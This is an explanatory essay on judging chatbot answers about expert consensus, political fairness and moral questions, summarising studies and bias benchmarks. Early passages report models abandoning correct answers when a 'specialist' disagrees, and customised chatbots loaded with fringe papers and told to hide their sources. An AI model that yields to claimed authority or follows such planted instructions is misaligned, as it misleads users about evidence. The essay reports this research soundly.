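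Models can lose accuracy even if they change wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. When the specialist disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 26% of its wrong answers and 23% of its right ones. But 85% of its answers were initially right, so it gained about 4 percentage points from corrections and lost about 20 from changing right answers. In general, if a is the share of answers that are initially right, a model benefits only if its rate of changing wrong answers is more than a/(1 − a) times its rate of changing right ones. At 90% accuracy, the rate must be more than nine times as high.

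The word "specialist" was not always the main cause. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up nearly as many right answers when an unnamed assistant disagreed as when a specialist did, and the label made Gemini 2.0 Flash give up fewer. In a stricter comparison, where both kinds of disagreement came with the same short argument, the label raised the rate of changed answers by 4 to 6 points in three older commercial models and by an average of 2 points in the four newer ones.

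The "specialist" here was another AI, but human titles have a similar effect on some models. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions with a line saying that someone thought a particular answer was right. When that answer was wrong, the models generally did worse the more senior the endorser was. On one set of medical questions, a version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 2 points of accuracy when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer and 36 points when a board-certified physician did, and it also became more confident in its mistakes.

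Some deference to experts is reasonable. If a model and an independent specialist are each right 90% of the time and they disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is equally likely to be right. But in the experiment by Tang and Lin, the model could check the excerpt again. C has no such excerpt, but a good answer to it describes what many economists think, so one more opinion should hardly change it. If the panel was divided 18–12–10 and a user says her uncle, a labour economist, also disagrees, counting him lowers the share who agree from 45% to 44%. A chatbot that switches from "yes" to "no" because she mentions him gives her no new evidence about jobs. If her uncle has a good argument, she should ask the chatbot how other economists answer it.

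### Fringe science

Collins, Grote and colleagues showed in *Large language models eroding science understanding* (April 2026) how easily someone can replace the consensus in a chatbot's answers. They chose ten papers on each of two physics topics from viXra, an archive of "alternative" science, and uploaded them to customised versions of ChatGPT. They told these versions to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to reveal their source. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and nobody had to retrain the model.

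Two physicists wrote the questions and marked the answers out of ten. On gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT 5.1 scored between 6 and 10, and the customised version between 0 and 2. The physicists also asked whether the fine-structure constant, a basic number in physics, can be derived from the best way of packing spheres. The ordinary version found no theoretical basis for the idea, but the customised version answered yes and described how. The researchers who were not physicists said they would have needed help to tell the good answers from the bad.

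This demonstration, which used 11 questions, shows that fluency and technical detail are no sign that an answer represents the views of a field, and that a user of someone else's customised chatbot may not know which documents it relies on. It doesn't show that ordinary ChatGPT promotes fringe science, and the researchers had no reason to think that anyone would come across these particular chatbots.

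Collins and colleagues argue that ordinary chatbots agree with mainstream views because those views dominate technical writing on the internet. If they are right, the agreement should be less reliable on topics about which little has been written. They asked several models to write up a fictional discovery involving a neutron star of ten solar masses. Only one or two flagged that neutron stars cannot be that heavy, and none flagged that the detector could not have picked up the event. A chatbot that reproduces a field's settled conclusions well may therefore still be a poor guide to what the field's experts would say about a new case.

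### Who counts as an expert

An answer that reports expert opinion depends on someone's choice of experts. Goldman defines an expert as someone who knows substantially more truths about a field than most people do and can use that knowledge to answer new questions in it. He distinguishes this from a reputation for expertise. Surveys can only select people by reputation, based on their jobs, degrees or publications.

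The choice of experts can reverse the result. Suppose 12 of the 40 economists specialise in low-wage work, and three of them agree that the rise would cost jobs, seven disagree and two are uncertain. Of the other 28, 15 agree, five disagree and eight are uncertain. The full panel then leans towards "yes" by 18 to 12, while the specialists lean towards "no" by seven to three. The specialists know the studies better, but they may also have built their careers on one side of the argument.

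Experts cannot settle for outsiders who counts as an expert, because scientists judge each other partly by their own opinions on the subject. Each camp may therefore recognise its own members as the real experts. The best response is to name the group whose views are being used and, where two sensible choices of group give different results, to report both. This doesn't remove the problem, but it lets readers see that a claim about what "economists think" depends on which economists were counted.

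### When the consensus is wrong

Experts have sometimes agreed on things that turned out to be false. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium causes most of them. A chatbot that accurately reported the earlier consensus would have misled its users.

But such cases help a layperson only if she can tell in advance which consensus will turn out to be wrong. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of the claims experts agree on are wrong, and that she suspects 60% of the wrong claims but also 30% of the right ones. Fewer than 10% of the claims she suspects are wrong, so she would do better to accept the consensus even when it seems doubtful to her. Her intuition would have to be far more accurate than this to justify overruling the experts.

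The objection is stronger against presenting a consensus as certain than against reporting it. "Nearly all specialists now think so, mainly because of these trials" remains a true description of the evidence even if the specialists later change their minds, but "this is proven" does not. When there are serious dissenters, a good answer can also include their claims and the evidence that would support them.

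### Dissent for hire and forbidden dissent

Companies and governments can change what experts appear to think. From the 1950s, American tobacco companies paid for research and publicity that exaggerated expert disagreement and made the link between smoking and cancer look less certain than it was. In 1948, the Soviet authorities banned the teaching of genetics, and biologists who had defended it lost their posts, so the public saw less disagreement than there was.

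Goldman's likelihood ratio applies to both dissent and agreement. A consultant whose job is to deny that smoking causes cancer will deny it whether or not it does, so his dissent has a ratio of 1. The agreement of a biologist who would lose her job for disagreeing also has a ratio of 1. A count of experts should therefore leave out anyone who would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. It shouldn't leave people out just because they have a paying client, since some of them would report a result the client didn't want.

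A layperson can sometimes find out who paid for a study, but pressure inside a profession is much harder to see because people who keep quiet leave no record. A language model may make this pressure even harder to see if it learns mainly from what people publish. Collins and colleagues warn that a change in the balance of online discussion could alter a chatbot's answers on contested science, even if nobody tampered with the chatbot. So if an industry publishes a large amount of material online casting doubt on a finding, a chatbot may report the finding as controversial even though its developers never intended that.

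### Experts who share a political leaning

If most economists on a panel wanted a higher minimum wage for political reasons, they might too readily believe that raising it eliminates no jobs. Miller includes social diversity among his conditions because of shared biases like this. Such a panel still has value, but the objection changes how much each answer counts.

Suppose an economist who favours minimum wages has a 40% chance of saying that a rise reduces employment if it does, and a 10% chance of saying so if it doesn't. If she says that it does, the likelihood ratio in favour of that claim is 0.4/0.1, or 4. If she says that it doesn't, the ratio in favour of that claim is only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Her answer is better evidence when it goes against her politics. The same is true of an economist who opposes minimum wages and finds that a rise did no harm.

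The 2013 poll suggests that political preferences did not fully determine economists' factual answers. Forty-seven percent of the panel thought the rise was desirable, but only 32% denied that it would make work noticeably harder to find, so at least 15% supported the policy without denying that effect. This is reassuring, but economists could still be biased in which questions they study or which results they find worth publishing.

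### What a layperson can look up

Someone who gets an answer to C can check some of its subclaims. If the chatbot says that most economists agree, she can ask who surveyed them, when, and what the exact question was, and then find the survey herself. The claim loses much of its force if the survey does not exist or was about a different rise. She can also look up who was on the panel, who paid for the studies each side cites, and whether the dissenters work in the field. If she is using a customised chatbot, she can put the same question to the ordinary version.

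She cannot check as easily whether the economists reached their views independently, whether their methods can detect job losses, or whether people with other views have left the profession. On these points she has to trust economists to criticise one another, and journals and universities to let them. She has some reason for that trust if economists publicly disagree about other things and have changed their minds when new evidence appeared.

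If the chatbot can't cite a survey or an official review, its claim about what economists think is its own estimate. That estimate may be good, since the chatbot was trained on a great deal of economics. But she should give it less weight than a published count, especially if the chatbot changed it after she mentioned an expert who disagreed.

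## Whether competing political and moral positions are fairly represented

Experts can tell a voter how often doctors have broken the rules where assisted dying is legal, but not how much that should count against a dying person's wishes. If she puts question D to a chatbot before a referendum, she may therefore want a fair account of the competing positions more than a verdict. Researchers and companies have defined fairness in at least five ways, and an answer can meet one definition but fail another.

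| Standard | What an evaluator compares | What counts as fair |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | Replies to matching requests from opposed sides | Both sides get equal depth, care and willingness to help |
| Balanced approval | How much people on each side approve of one answer | Approval is equal, and neither side could be happier without a loss to the other |
| Overton pluralism | The positions in an answer and the positions people reasonably hold | The answer sets out the whole range |
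| Ideological Turing test | A description of a position and what its supporters say | Supporters recognise the view as their own |
| Editorial standards | An answer and a set of written rules | The answer breaks none of the rules |

### Paired prompts

If one user asks for a persuasive essay in favour of legal assisted dying and another asks for one against it, an even-handed chatbot will write two essays of similar quality. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests this with 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The pairs include requests for essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence.

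An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read both replies in each pair and judged even-handedness by comparing the depth of the analysis, the strength of the evidence and the willingness to help. A model scores badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The grader separately recorded whether each reply acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

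Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as about equal. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), the newer Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%.

Anthropic was evaluating its own model. It wrote the definition, trains Claude to meet it, and used a Claude model as the grader. It also ran Claude with its usual standing instructions, which ask for balance, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic says such instructions can noticeably affect the result. Two findings count against simple favouritism. Two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude, and when GPT-5 graded a sample of the pairs, it agreed with Claude's verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human raters agreed on only 85% of pairs in a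 similar exercise.

The graders disagreed most about Llama 4's replies. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply only said the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked. Claude marked such pairs as failures. Graders with the same instructions can therefore apply "even-handed" differently.

Any two long replies will differ somewhat, and a score for paired prompts doesn't show how much of the difference is political. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) therefore included control pairs in *Poli-Bias*. They described imaginary violations of international law, such as one country attacking another, and then swapped the countries' names. Some pairs involved real rivals, such as Russia and Ukraine. The controls involved fictional countries or countries without recent conflicts, such as France and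 Germany, where swapping the names should matter little.

An AI judge scored the difference between the two replies from 0 to 15. All seven models tested treated the rivals less evenly than the controls, with gaps of 0.5 to 2.1 points. The differences attributable to politics appeared mostly in word choice and in who got the blame. Differences in depth of argument were common even for fictional countries, so an evaluator who looked only at depth could mistake ordinary variation for bias.

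### OpenAI's five signs of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) examines single replies instead of pairs. Its roughly 500 questions cover 100 topics, each in five versions that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 grades the replies for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view in political terms, beyond correcting facts
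- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- emphasising one side when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer
- refusing a political question without good reason

The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored as high as 0.107 and 0.138, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. All the models did well on neutral or slightly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. Strongly charged liberal questions shifted the replies most.

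OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most replies have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in a thousand were political, up to 10% of the political replies could be biased without exceeding 0.01% of the total. At 2.6 billion messages a day, 0.01% would be about 260,000. OpenAI designed the test, supplied the grader and examined only its own models, so the result is better evidence of improvement between versions than of how ChatGPT compares with its competitors.

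### Balanced approval

Neither company asked people on the two sides what they thought of the answers. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, judge neutrality solely by how much each side approves of an answer. They first discard any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. From the remaining answers, they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides, which they call the point of maximum equal approval.

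The definition was tested on 20 American disputes over values, including abortion, gun control and immigration. Each issue had ten questions from Reddit, some neutral and some strongly partisan. Five models answered every question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer made up of a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

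The 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues. They then read one answer on each issue, without knowing which model had written it, and rated how much they agreed with seven statements about it, which produced 208,152 ratings. The table shows average agreement with "I approve of this AI response", where 0 means strong disagreement, 0.5 is the midpoint and 0.75 means agreement.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
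|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Four of the five models' usual answers leaned liberal, GPT-5.4's the most. Liberals and conservatives approved of Grok's answers almost equally on average, but approval was low on both sides. Both sides approved more of the balanced answers, which is why Stray and colleagues don't count equal approval alone as neutrality. Grok's average also hides leans in both directions. For example, its answers leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation.

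On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, so people who disagreed about gun control could approve of the same description of the dispute. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and each side's approval of it was less than 10% lower than for an answer entirely on its side. The drop was sometimes much larger, as on abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

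Approval of an answer doesn't show that it is accurate. If both sides believe the same false statistic, correcting it could lower approval from both. Stray and colleagues suspect that their method encourages accuracy because each side will notice claims that unfairly help the other. They didn't test this, and the disputes they chose were about values. A score of 0.68 is also less than full agreement, so the average participant found the balanced answers acceptable rather than excellent.

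### Coverage and validity

Two paragraphs, one for each side, may leave out most of the positions people hold. Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of views that people consider acceptable in public debate at a given time. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on the subject, recommend measuring it with two fractions:

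- Coverage is the number of supported positions that the answer presents, divided by the number of supported positions.
- Validity is the number of supported positions that the answer presents, divided by the number of positions it presents.

Suppose a survey finds five positions on assisted dying:

1. Any competent adult should be able to have it.
2. Only people with a terminal illness should.
3. It should be illegal because intentional killing is wrong.
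4. It should be illegal because old and disabled people would come under pressure to die.
5. It should stay illegal, but nobody should prosecute relatives who help out of compassion.

A chatbot presents positions 1, 2 and 3 and adds a fourth, that a jury should vote on every request. Nobody in the survey supports the fourth position. The chatbot presents three of the five supported positions, so its coverage is 3/5, or 0.60. Three of the four positions it presents have support, so its validity is 3/4, or 0.75.

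Both numbers are necessary because a chatbot can raise coverage by listing as many positions as possible. If it added ten more positions, including the two it had missed, coverage would rise to 1 but validity would fall to 5/14, or about 0.36. The voter would then have to tell the five real positions from nine that nobody holds.

The evaluator must also avoid counting one position twice. If the chatbot had repeated position 1 in different words instead of inventing the jury, it would still have covered only three positions. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) matches positions in pairs, so once a position in the answer is matched to one in the reference list, neither can be matched again.

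In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the people who hold a position decide whether an answer represents it properly. They asked 1,208 Americans for their views on 60 questions, had them vote on one another's statements, and used the votes to group people with similar views. Participants also rated how well eight models' answers represented their own views. An answer counted as covering a position if the group holding that position gave it an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

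The models covered between 35% and 41% of the positions on average. An answer that covered one position per question would have scored about 17%. Counting a position as covered if any of the eight models represented it would have raised coverage to only 69%. The test is demanding, because a group may not feel represented by a single sentence about its view. It also measures only coverage, so it wouldn't penalise the jury proposal.

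How well an answer represents competing views depends on whether an evaluator counts positions or people. Participants' views on gun control fell into six positions, and in one example an answer covers two of them, so its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. But about 61% of participants held one of those two positions and about 5% held the other, so the answer represents roughly two-thirds of the people.

### Recognition by the other side

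An answer can include a position and still describe it badly. A chatbot could mention opposition to assisted dying but explain it as "some religious people feel uncomfortable with change", which few opponents would accept as their reason. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test for this in 2011, the ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. Someone tries to write as a supporter of a view she rejects, and real supporters try to tell her text from texts by people who hold it.

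If 20 opponents of assisted dying each read one genuine statement and one imitation and guessed which was the imitation, about ten would be right. Guessing would produce 15 or more right answers only about 2% of the time, so luck would be an unlikely explanation for that result.

Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side in ways that side would recognise and support. But Anthropic's paired prompts don't measure whether supporters would recognise their own views, because the graders are AI systems, not supporters of either side. Two essays could be equally long and detailed even if one gave reasons that supporters of its position found absurd.

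Passing the test is also only limited evidence of fairness. A language model has learned from large amounts of partisan writing, so it may be able to imitate a side's style very well when a user asks for it, but still describe that side unfairly in an answer to D, when nobody has asked it to speak for anyone. Supporters may also recognise an argument as typical of their view and still know of a better one.

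### Editorial rules

Newspaper editors usually decide whether an article is fair by applying rules rather than polling readers. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) took this approach for Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. They interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals and turned the interviewees' criteria into a flowchart that ends in a verdict of neutral or not neutral.

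The flowchart begins with the type of question, because a reply that is fair for one type may be unfair for another. If a user asks for a case against assisted dying, the model should write it. If the question contains a loaded premise, such as "Why do doctors want to kill the disabled?", the model should correct the premise without overcorrecting. If the user asks what the law should be, the model should give a balanced answer.

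Experts who applied the rules independently agreed fairly well on neutrality (0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much less on whether factual claims were correct (0.39), often because they differed on how strict to be about words such as "most". The higher agreement on neutrality shows that people can apply these rules consistently, not that neutrality is a plainer fact than those claims. Other rules might produce equally consistent but different verdicts. Wilde and colleagues say that reasonable people can disagree with their rules. Outsiders can't examine the full flowcharts because they are proprietary.

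AI judges then applied the standards to four models' answers to 3,135 questions.

| Model | Passed on neutrality | Contained no false claim | Direction of failures with a clear lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 4.9 left for every 1 right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 12.7 left for every 1 right |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% | 15.5 left for every 1 right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 4.2 right for every 1 left |

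The ratios make the imbalance look larger than it is because they leave out the answers that passed. At most about 16.5% of Claude's answers failed and leaned left, and about 1.3% failed and leaned right. The neutrality judge used an earlier Claude model, which is a reason for caution about Claude's pass rate, although the judge's verdicts generally matched the experts'.

GPT-5.5 had by far the best record on facts but a worse one than Claude or Gemini on neutrality. So a voter who checks every statistic in an answer about assisted dying learns little about whether the answer is fair to both sides.

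### The same answer under different standards

Which companies' models rank as fairest depends on the standard. Grok scored 96% on paired prompts and had nearly equal approval from both sides, but came last on neutrality in NewsBench. The tests used different versions of Grok, which may explain part of the difference. But the standards also measure different things, as four possible answers to D show.

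| Answer | Likely to pass | Likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph for legalisation, one against, and a sentence on trade-offs | Balanced approval | Overton pluralism, because it covers only two of the five positions |
| A list of all five positions that attributes position 3 to discomfort with change | A count of the positions | Ideological Turing test |
| A persuasive essay for legalisation, from a model that would write an equally good one against it | Paired prompts | Overton pluralism and balanced approval |
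| "I can't discuss this", whichever side asks | A test that looks only for a lean towards one side | Any test that requires a helpful answer |

The third answer is fair if the voter asked for an essay and unfair if she just asked D. Even-handedness describes how a system treats different users, so she can't judge it from the one reply she receives. Balanced approval applies to a single answer, but measuring it requires people from both sides. Of the five standards, Overton pluralism fits D best when the voter wants to know what positions exist, and the ideological Turing test fits best when she wants to understand a position she rejects.

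Meeting one standard can also make it harder to meet another. Stray and colleagues point out that adding a group's perspective always improves coverage, but it makes the answer longer and may reduce another group's approval. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their results with an earlier study in which people judged how politically slanted models were. Models that covered more positions tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. The comparison included only seven models, so the pattern could easily be chance, but covering more positions clearly doesn't reliably make a model seem more neutral.

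### Whether neutrality is possible

All of these standards face the objection that no answer can be neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) give several reasons in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. The only views between left and right are moderate ones, which are also political positions. Allowing assisted dying only for the terminally ill, an apparent compromise on D, is itself a policy that people on both sides reject. Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality also rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone ranks highly.

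Word choice raises the same problem. Supporters usually say "assisted dying" and many opponents say "assisted suicide", so a chatbot that uses either term adopts one side's vocabulary. It also has to present one side first, and Tennant and colleagues found that reversing the order of arguments can change a model's recommendation.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, which makes the objection more precise. A chatbot could follow the same rules for every side and its developer could intend to favour none, but a fair description of all five positions may still persuade more people to support legalisation than to oppose it. Rawls considered neutrality of effect impossible. None of the five standards requires it, and it would be strange to require it, because an answer that had to keep opinion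 evenly divided would sometimes have to omit a good argument.

Fisher and colleagues answer their own objection by citing the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree. A model that calls an action an "invasion" when one country does it and a "security operation" when another does is less neutral than a model that uses the same word for both, even if no word is perfectly neutral. This reply justifies calling one model more neutral than another, but not calling a model simply neutral. It also leaves open which standard of neutrality to use, and which of two models is more neutral can depend on the standard.

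Developers can also choose how a model falls short of neutrality. Fisher and colleagues list refusing, giving related information without answering, presenting all reasonable views, and answering with an open statement of the bias. Each has drawbacks. Refusal can keep people from learning what their rights are, and even stating a fact without comment can seem partisan. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model gives only the current share, they may think it endorses that share.

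### Extreme positions

Equal treatment may reward whichever side asks for more. Suppose one party wants to raise a tax from 20% to 22% and the other wants to leave it at 20%. A chatbot that describes both proposals and suggests a compromise will propose about 21%. If the first party demands 40% instead, the compromise rises to 30%, even though nobody has offered a new argument. Equal space would also give a position held by a tiny group as much room as one held by millions of people.

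Of these standards, paired prompts are the most exposed to this problem, because they test whether two requests get equal help, not whether the two positions deserve it. Anthropic says Claude should make the best case for "most" viewpoints, not all, which leaves the company to decide the exceptions. Balanced approval is less exposed because it depends on the people who hold each position, not on what a party demands. Overton pluralism can weight positions by their number of supporters.

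But weighting positions by popularity can neglect one that is right but rare. In a society where few people opposed slavery, an answer weighted this way would have given abolition one sentence. A sensible compromise is for the chatbot to describe a rare position to the voter in full and mention that few people hold it. She can then consider its arguments without thinking that half the public agrees with them.

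Factual claims need a different rule, since giving equal space to a settled finding and its denial would be false balance. An answer on assisted dying that otherwise gives each side equal space should still present the evidence, with its uncertainties, on whether old people have come under pressure to die where the practice is legal.

### Who decides what is reasonable

Overton pluralism covers only "reasonable" positions, and people disagree about which those are. Poole-Dayan and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. Because either condition is enough, the definition might admit a popular prejudice that lacks such evidence, as well as a careful argument that only a few philosophers accept. Fisher and colleagues note that Rawls deliberately left "reasonable" vague.

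The range also depends on whom researchers ask. The survey behind those coverage scores was American, and a Dutch survey about assisted dying might produce a different list of five positions. Groups may also want to shorten the list in their own favour. One might remove position 3 as a religious doctrine with no place in lawmaking, and another might remove position 1 as a licence for killing.

An evaluator should name the population, the date and the rule for leaving positions out, as with panels of experts. If coverage of assisted dying is reported as 0.60 with an American list of positions and 0.40 with a Dutch one, a user in the Netherlands can see that the 0.40 applies to her. A chatbot can similarly say "these are the main positions in the current British debate" instead of "these are the reasonable positions".

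### Slant in the eye of the rater

People may see bias because of their own views. In a 1985 experiment, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television news reports about a massacre in Beirut. Each group thought the reports were biased against its side. If a voter feels that an answer about assisted dying treats her side unfairly, the answer may be biased, or it may only seem so because of her views.

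AI raters also disagree about neutrality. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked four models to judge encyclopedia articles about 1,394 politicians, with one version of each from Wikipedia and one from Grokipedia, which xAI's Grok writes. All four used the same eight-part definition of neutrality, but DeepSeek judged 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%. The percentage reported by an AI audit can therefore depend as much on the model chosen as on the articles.

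The ranking of the two encyclopedias was more consistent. All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia, though Grok's scores showed the smallest difference. So raters' different thresholds make absolute scores unreliable, but some rankings can still be reliable. It also helps to hide from raters which side is which. When Abboud and colleagues hid the countries' names from their AI judges, the scores changed only a little, which suggests that the judges' biases about particular countries didn't produce the result.

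Balanced approval does not require an unbiased rater. The test is whether raters from both sides, who are assumed to be partial, find the answer acceptable. This works only if the two sides are about equally quick to complain. If one side distrusts AI in general, its low ratings will look like evidence of slant even when the answer is fair.

### Neutrality rules for American government contracts

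In the United States, the choice of standard has financial consequences. In July 2025, as Stray and colleagues note, the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. President Trump's order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies only to language models that federal agencies buy.

The order's first principle is that models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is that they should be nonpartisan tools, and that developers should not intentionally build ideological judgements into their answers unless the user asks for such judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. A supplier that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay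 for removing its system.

The order doesn't choose among the five standards or set a passing score. It lets suppliers meet part of the second principle by disclosing their standing instructions, specifications or test results. Such disclosure resembles the openness about bias that Fisher and colleagues list as one substitute for neutrality. Accepting test results also makes the companies' own evaluations commercially valuable, which is another reason for outsiders to repeat them.

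Supporters such as David Sacks, the White House AI adviser when Trump signed the order, argue that taxpayers shouldn't pay for systems with a hidden political agenda. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. The finding that the usual answers of four out of five models leaned liberal gives this concern some support.

Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, and Senator Ed Markey, object that the government is using its buying power to influence the output of private companies' AI systems. They also doubt that the order itself is neutral, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma and gives no example from the right. Supporters can answer that one example doesn't limit a general rule. But an official who applied the rule only to liberal bias would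 miss Grok 4.3, whose failures in NewsBench leaned right. The policy's neutrality will depend on whether agencies enforce it against both liberal and conservative bias.

### What one reader can judge

Suppose the voter supports legalisation and reads a chatbot's answer to D. She can judge the part about her own side well because she knows her reasons. She will notice if the chatbot says that supporters want to save money on care.

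She is much less able to judge the part about her opponents. Much of what she knows about them may come from people who agree with her, so a weak version of their argument may look accurate. If the answer says that opponents are mainly religious and leaves out the disabled campaigners who fear pressure to die, she won't notice the omission.

As a result, her satisfaction can be stronger evidence that an answer is slanted towards her than that it is fair. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be fair, slanted towards her or slanted against her. In this invented example, she would be satisfied with 70% of fair answers, 95% of those slanted towards her and 20% of those slanted against her. If she is satisfied, the probability that the answer is slanted towards her rises from 33% to 51%, while the probability that it is fair rises only to 38%.

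Suppose an opponent of legalisation, whose reactions to slant mirror the voter's, is also satisfied with the answer. If the two judge it independently, the probability that it is fair rises to 56%, and the probability that it is slanted towards the voter falls to 22%. A second supporter would have made things worse, because she would probably like the same slanted answers. Someone who disagrees with the voter is therefore the most useful person to ask about the half of the answer that the voter can't judge.

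The opponent needs a specific task, because "Is this fair?" invites a general complaint about the other side. It is better to show him only the description of his own position and ask what is wrong with it and which important reason is missing. If he says it leaves out the pressure on disabled people, the voter can check whether it does. His objection that the answer describes her side too kindly deserves less weight, for the same reason that her judgement of his side does.

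### Using a chatbot alone

Many people who ask a question like D will have no opponent to consult, but they can still do better than reading a single answer and deciding whether it feels balanced.

The voter should begin without revealing her own view. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer positions when they are given the user's view. It is therefore better for her to ask "What are the main positions on assisted dying, and who holds them?" than "I think people should have this right, but what do others say?"

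She can then run a small version of the paired test by asking for the best case for legalisation in one conversation and the best case against it in another, with the wording otherwise identical. She should compare how specific the evidence is and how often each essay weakens its own case with "although" or "critics say". If one essay cites studies and the other only mentions feelings, she should distrust the chatbot's summary of the side that got the weaker essay. As in any consistency test, she should also repeat one request unchanged.

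Instead of consulting an opponent in person, the voter could read one page by a disability group that campaigns against legalisation and write down its main reasons. If the page gives six and the chatbot mentioned two, she has found a gap she could not have seen from the answer alone. If the chatbot attributed to opponents a reason that isn't on the page, she can look for it in a second group's statement before deciding that nobody holds it. One group doesn't speak for all opponents, so she should choose at least two that oppose legalisation for different reasons, such as a religious body and a group of palliative care doctors.

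She can also ask the chatbot to criticise its first answer as an opponent would. This takes seconds and may produce an argument that the first answer left out, which she can assess on its merits. But if the chatbot then approves its own revision, she has no new evidence that real opponents would, because the chatbot may still misunderstand their position.

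## Taking an AI's word on what is right

A voter who has read a fair account of the positions on assisted dying still has to choose one, and she may ask a chatbot which is right. If she accepts its answer because the chatbot gave it, without understanding the reasons, philosophers call this moral deference. Many of them think something is wrong with it even when the answer is correct.

Suppose Carol has agreed to sell her old laptop to her uncle for $200, then finds she could get $300 for it online. She asks a chatbot what to do, and it tells her to sell the laptop to her uncle.

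### Hills's argument against deference

The philosopher Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, uses the term "pure moral testimony" for a moral verdict that comes without reasons. Her argument against relying on it, which she first published in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), goes roughly as follows:

1. An action has moral worth only if it is right and the person does it for the reasons that make it right.
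2. To act for those reasons, she has to grasp why the action is right.
3. Pure moral testimony gives her the verdict without that grasp.
4. So if she acts on such testimony alone, her action lacks moral worth, even if the verdict is true.

Premise 1 comes from Immanuel Kant, who compared two shopkeepers. Both give customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and only the first one's action has moral worth. Hills adds a third, who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but what makes the action right played no part in his choice.

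Premise 3 depends on what it takes to grasp a reason, which Hills describes as a set of abilities. Carol understands why she should sell to her uncle if she can follow an explanation, give it in her own words, conclude from her promise that she should sell, and identify the promise as the reason when given that conclusion. She must also be able to do the last two in similar cases, such as when she has accepted a job and then receives a better offer. People acquire such abilities through practice, much as they learn to swim, so hearing the right answer is not enough to grasp the reason for it.

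McGrath emphasises that moral experts are hard to identify, but this doesn't fully explain why people are uneasy about deferring on moral questions. Hills points out that doubts about whether anyone's moral judgement is reliable apply to Carol's own judgement too, yet people think it is important to make up their own minds.

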